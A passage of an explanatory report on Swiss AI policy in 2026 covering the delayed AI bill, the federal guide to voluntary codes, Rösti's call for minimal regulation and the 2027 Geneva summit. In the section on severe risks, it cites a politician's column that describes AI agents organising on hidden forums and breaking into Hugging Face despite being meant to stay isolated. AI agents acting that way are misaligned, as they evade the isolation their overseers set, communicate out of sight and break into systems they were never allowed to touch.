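None of this fully answers Marti's question about legal certainty. Swiss exporters know that the AI Act, whose details may change again, applies to their EU business, but they do not know what Switzerland will require of them. The Federal Council was asking firms to wait until at least late 2026 to see a proposal, a deadline it justified by the size of the bill and the need to assess its effects.

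Exporters will probably face two sets of rules, but that need not be very costly. If the Swiss rules are lighter than the EU's and do not contradict them, the Zurich firm can build one product to the EU standard and sell it in both markets. It might need an extra notice for Swiss applicants, for example if Switzerland extends the duty to inform people about partly automated decisions. Compliance would be harder if Swiss law required a different kind of risk assessment or divided systems into different categories. Such differences are more likely when the rules are spread over many sectoral laws, unless somebody coordinates those laws.

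The AI Act does not apply to a firm that sells only in Switzerland and whose output stays there. Such a firm has the most to gain from the government's approach, but the people affected by its software may be worse off. A job applicant in Munich will benefit from the Act's high-risk rules when an employer uses new ranking software. An applicant in Zurich may benefit in practice if the employer buys the same product, but only Swiss law will protect them if the employer buys one made for the Swiss market.

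## The delayed bill, voluntary codes and global rules in 2026

On 10 February 2026, a year after the decision, Rösti chaired a meeting of the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board, where members of the government discuss digital policy with people from business, research, politics and civil society. Participants discussed how to implement the AI Convention, focusing on non-binding measures such as codes of ethics, standards and industry commitments. They looked in particular at ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries, according to the Swiss government's press release, *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Rösti's department is responsible for policy in both fields.

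Rösti said that transparency and traceability were key to public confidence in AI. He wanted everyone involved to have room to innovate without compromising fundamental rights. This is probably his clearest known statement on how the government's three aims relate. The Federal Council had told Marti only that they ranked equally, whereas Rösti seemed to treat rights as a limit on innovation. However, the statement is only paraphrased in a press release, and he gave no example of an innovation he would give up to protect rights.

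Voluntary transparency works better when outsiders would notice a breach. A newspaper that promises to label AI-generated pictures has good reason to do so, because readers and competitors may catch it if it does not. An employer that promises to tell applicants about its ranking software is under less pressure, because rejected applicants will rarely find out that it was used. Self-regulation is therefore relatively likely to work in the media, and success there would be weak evidence that it would work in recruitment or insurance.

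The participants broadly supported combining a legal framework with non-binding measures. According to the press release, non-binding measures also make practical sense because they can start sooner than legislation, which usually takes several years. In February 2025, the government had presented such measures mainly as a supplement to the law, but a year later they were also a way to act before there was a law.

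### What the bill will contain

The Federal Council took note of the first results on 28 October 2026. The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. The government had named all of these except risk assessment in February 2025.

With this addition, the bill is meant to close the two main gaps the government's lawyers found, in risk assessment and oversight. It is still undecided who will have to assess what. If only public bodies have this duty, a private employer could still buy ranking software without checking whether it disadvantages older applicants. If private firms have it too, the bill would be closer to the fuller implementation OFCOM sketched.

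The extent to which the bill will apply across sectors is also a little clearer. OFCOM still gives only data protection as an example of an area that needs general rules, but Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* adds transparency and non-discrimination. If the magazine is right, at least three of the bill's five subjects would have common rules, and "sector-specific" would mainly describe the further amendments to individual laws. That would answer some of the doubts federal offices had expressed about a purely sectoral approach.

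OFCOM also published a new survey of current and planned AI measures across the federal administration, in fields such as transport, energy, health and media. The survey is meant to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). This is useful for a sectoral approach because it can help reveal when two offices regulate the same problem differently or when neither regulates it. But the survey does not oblige any office to act, so it cannot replace the coordination that OFCOM had considered necessary in its options report.

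### A guide to writing voluntary codes

The second result, OFCOM's guide to an AI code of conduct, comes from Rösti's part of the work. It is for associations and companies that want to write voluntary rules on their use of AI. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a text.

The different levels are sensible, since a small business that uses a chatbot to draft letters does not need the same code as a hospital group. But two organisations can both truthfully say they have a code based on the federal guide even when one has promised far more than the other. Customers will therefore learn little from knowing that an organisation has a code unless they read it.

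The guide saves work for organisations that already want a code, but it gives the others no new reason to adopt one. The least careful firms are probably the least likely to do so. A code without legal force gives a rejected job applicant no right to an explanation. OFCOM itself had doubted that self-regulation alone would be enough.

There is still a good case for publishing the guide before the bill. Associations can find out which commitments are workable, and the FDJP could use their experience when it drafts the binding rules. But businesses may later cite their codes as proof that they need no further duties. The government can guard against this by checking whether firms keep their commitments, but OFCOM's description of the guide mentions no such check.

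The guide is also only a tool, whereas the Federal Council had asked DETEC for a complete plan for the non-binding measures by the end of 2026. In October, OFCOM described this plan as still to be drawn up and gave no date.

### The later consultation

The bill was originally due to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation will now take place in spring 2027. OFCOM gives the new date but no reason for the delay. The Federal Council had already called the bill large in May 2025, and the section on risk assessment may have added to the work, but this is speculation.

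A delay of a few months is short for a law of this kind. The bill still has to pass parliament and possibly a referendum, so it will probably not take effect before 2029. Until then, the voluntary codes and existing, mostly technology-neutral law will be the main rules for AI in the private sector.

The delay also affects other proposals that the government had put off by pointing to the bill. In 2023, Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the National Council, called for rules on deepfakes (deceptively realistic AI-generated images, sound or video) in the public sphere. The Federal Council opposed his motion and later said parliament could raise the subject in the consultation draft due at the end of 2026, according to datenrecht.ch. The National Council rejected the motion in May 2025. It has since called for action on sexualised deepfakes, but the draft it was supposed to wait for has still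 not appeared.

Angela Müller, who runs the Zurich office of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made her accusation of business lobbying to Heimann in June 2026, almost five months before the interim results, so it is not evidence about the latest delay. Firms that sell only in Switzerland benefit from every year without new duties, but a later bill prolongs the uncertainty for exporters and their associations, who want to know which rules to expect. No public information connects the new date to lobbying.

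Beat Jans's FDJP is responsible for the late bill. Jans is a Social Democrat and not an obvious ally of business groups. In *«Ich bin offen für Alternativen zu den Bilateralen»* (2026), Lara Knuchel of the news site Watson explains that she spoke to Jans in late November about whether the Federal Council was sleeping through the regulation of AI. That was a fair question for Jans, who is better placed than Rösti to explain the timetable. Jans had defended the interests of the digital economy in parliament in September 2025, so there is little sign that he wanted strict rules and Rösti stopped them.

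Müller's proposal differs from the government's plan in substance as well as speed. She wants AI companies to meet certain conditions before their products reach the market, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and wants conditions for those who use AI too. She also calls for more public research to create alternatives to the tools of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which public authorities and schools can now hardly avoid. This dependence is a problem for a bill aimed mainly at public bodies, because a tax office can explain an AI-assisted decision only if its supplier provides the necessary information, and the office has little bargaining power against a company of that size.

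Parliament is also preparing for these debates. Almost 30 members of both chambers have formed a group that wants good conditions for AI innovation and responsible use of the technology, according to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l’IA* (2026). The group planned to start work in the winter session of 2026. Its two aims are close to the government's, but it is unclear from them which one the group would put first when they conflict.

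### Rösti's "minimal" rules for the world

Rösti was more explicit about international rules than he had been about Swiss ones. On 8 July 2026, he spoke to journalists in Geneva after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew participants from 170 countries. "It is up to the United Nations to present minimal regulation," he said, according to Corriere del Ticino's *IA* (2026). He warned against overdoing regulation and suggested that the AI industry set up a system to certify companies' good practice.

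These remarks concern global governance, not the Swiss bill, but the reasoning is similar. In September, Rösti repeated that regulation should be minimal so as not to hamper innovation, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026).

"Minimal" can mean few rules or lenient ones. A treaty that only required outside inspectors to test the most capable models before release would be short but demanding. Rösti has not said which he means. His concern about innovation suggests lenient rules, but he has not ruled out a small number of strict ones.

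His certification proposal goes further than OFCOM's guide, because a certificate requires somebody to check the company. Conformity assessments under the AI Act, by contrast, check a particular system. A certified company with sound procedures and trained staff could still release a model with a dangerous flaw. The value of a certificate would also depend on who issues it and whether a company can lose it. If the industry runs the scheme itself, the certifiers may be reluctant to fail the firms that pay them.

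Two days earlier, Rösti had struck a rather different tone at the UN dialogue, where he spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026. He said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and called on governments to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He had also emphasised the danger of disinformation in 2023.

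The two statements are compatible, since one can want both strong human rights and few global rules. But on 6 July Rösti was presenting a position shared by dozens of governments, while the press remarks were about Swiss goals. The press remarks are therefore better evidence of what he and the Federal Council want, though they do not show whether his own opinion differs from that of his colleagues.

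### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit, which Rösti had proposed in Paris, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. He told the journalists in July that he did not want the summit's final message to focus on the threats of AI. He hoped to present Switzerland as a centre of innovation "able to provide solutions for all" and to attract AI companies. Businesses would discuss useful applications in parallel meetings.

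This emphasis was part of the plan from early on. In their June 2025 paper proposing the summit, DETEC and the foreign ministry listed demonstrating Swiss excellence in AI first among the summit's purposes. Another purpose was to defend Geneva's position as a centre of digital diplomacy against New York and cities in the Gulf and Europe. The departments also argued that the world would increasingly need governance that allows innovation and trade while controlling risks appropriately. The paper went to the Federal Council in the names of Rösti and the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis.

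In August 2026, the Federal Council chose two priorities for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva: AI as a driver of innovation and well-being, and its reliable and responsible use. It gave them the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The summit is expected to cost about six million francs, with part of the money coming from outside contributors, including companies. The government has said that sponsors must have no influence.

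Rösti explained the motto at a forum in Bern on 15 September, saying that business and research would mainly provide the innovation, while the state's role concerned trust. He said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He also said that no country alone could answer many of the open questions about AI regulation. He added that the summit would give the national debate a framework but would not replace domestic politics.

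A host may reasonably want to advertise its economy, and a summit of only warnings would probably achieve little. But there seems to be less reason for the host to have a view on the final message a year in advance. If the participating governments conclude in June 2027 that the risks are most urgent, a more cheerful declaration would not be very informative and might do little for trust.

### The dispute over severe risks

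Some Swiss politicians think Rösti has the priorities wrong. Two days after the forum, Hurni (2026), in *IA*, a column for the newspaper Blick, accused him of standing still while repeating the words "minimal regulation". Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, parliament's smaller chamber, pointed out that AI developers themselves were calling for a coordinated slowdown. He also cited AI agents that had organised themselves on hidden forums and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other.

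Hurni wants Switzerland to use the summit to promote an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He proposes three goals for the negotiations:

- a ban on letting AI systems improve themselves autonomously
- neutral observers who report on AI according to scientific criteria
- the possibility of moratoria once AI reaches scientifically defined thresholds

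The government designed its sectoral approach for AI used within particular sectors. The financial market authority can supervise a bank's credit software, and the medical authorities can assess a diagnostic system. But an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers belongs to no particular sector, and its developer is probably outside Switzerland. Swiss law can punish some of the consequences, but it can hardly control how an American or Chinese company trains its models. Rösti's own point that one country cannot answer these questions alone applies especially here.

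Rösti and Hurni draw different conclusions from Switzerland's position. In July, Rösti noted that the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI capacity. He said Switzerland could offer good advice as a neutral intermediary but had to keep its relative weight in mind. Hurni thinks that a technically competent country outside the race is well placed to make a proposal, and that the AI powers would then at least have to reject it openly. He concedes that it will not be easy. Donald Trump had already dismissed the call for a slowdown by pointing to international competition.

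The AI Convention's flexible wording on companies gives Rösti's side a better argument than the one about innovation. An agreement on severe risks would not be much use without the United States and China, and they are more likely to accept a few limited rules than an inspection agency. This supports starting with modest rules, but not keeping the risks out of the summit's final message, since governments are unlikely to agree on even modest rules against dangers they prefer not to emphasise.

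Calls to focus on risks came from well beyond the Social Democrats. On 2 October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from all parliamentary groups, including that of Rösti's own Swiss People's Party, wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit, although a few supporters in each group do not make a majority.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, and 14 co-signatories had submitted a motion in the autumn session. It would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to advance an international process towards a binding agreement, as ambitious as possible, on severe risks from especially capable AI. By mid-November, the Federal Council had opposed the motion, though it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

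The government is preparing to ratify a binding AI treaty that Rösti had promoted, so it can hardly object to such treaties in principle. It could more plausibly object that the motion would commit Switzerland to an ambitious outcome before the summit, which could make it harder for the country to act as a neutral host. Rösti's preference for minimal rules also suggests he would oppose such a commitment. The objection that two days are too short to negotiate a treaty would be weaker, because the motion only calls for a process.

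Parliament can adopt the motion despite the Federal Council's opposition. If both chambers do so, the government will have to pursue a binding agreement, whether or not Rösti considers it minimal.
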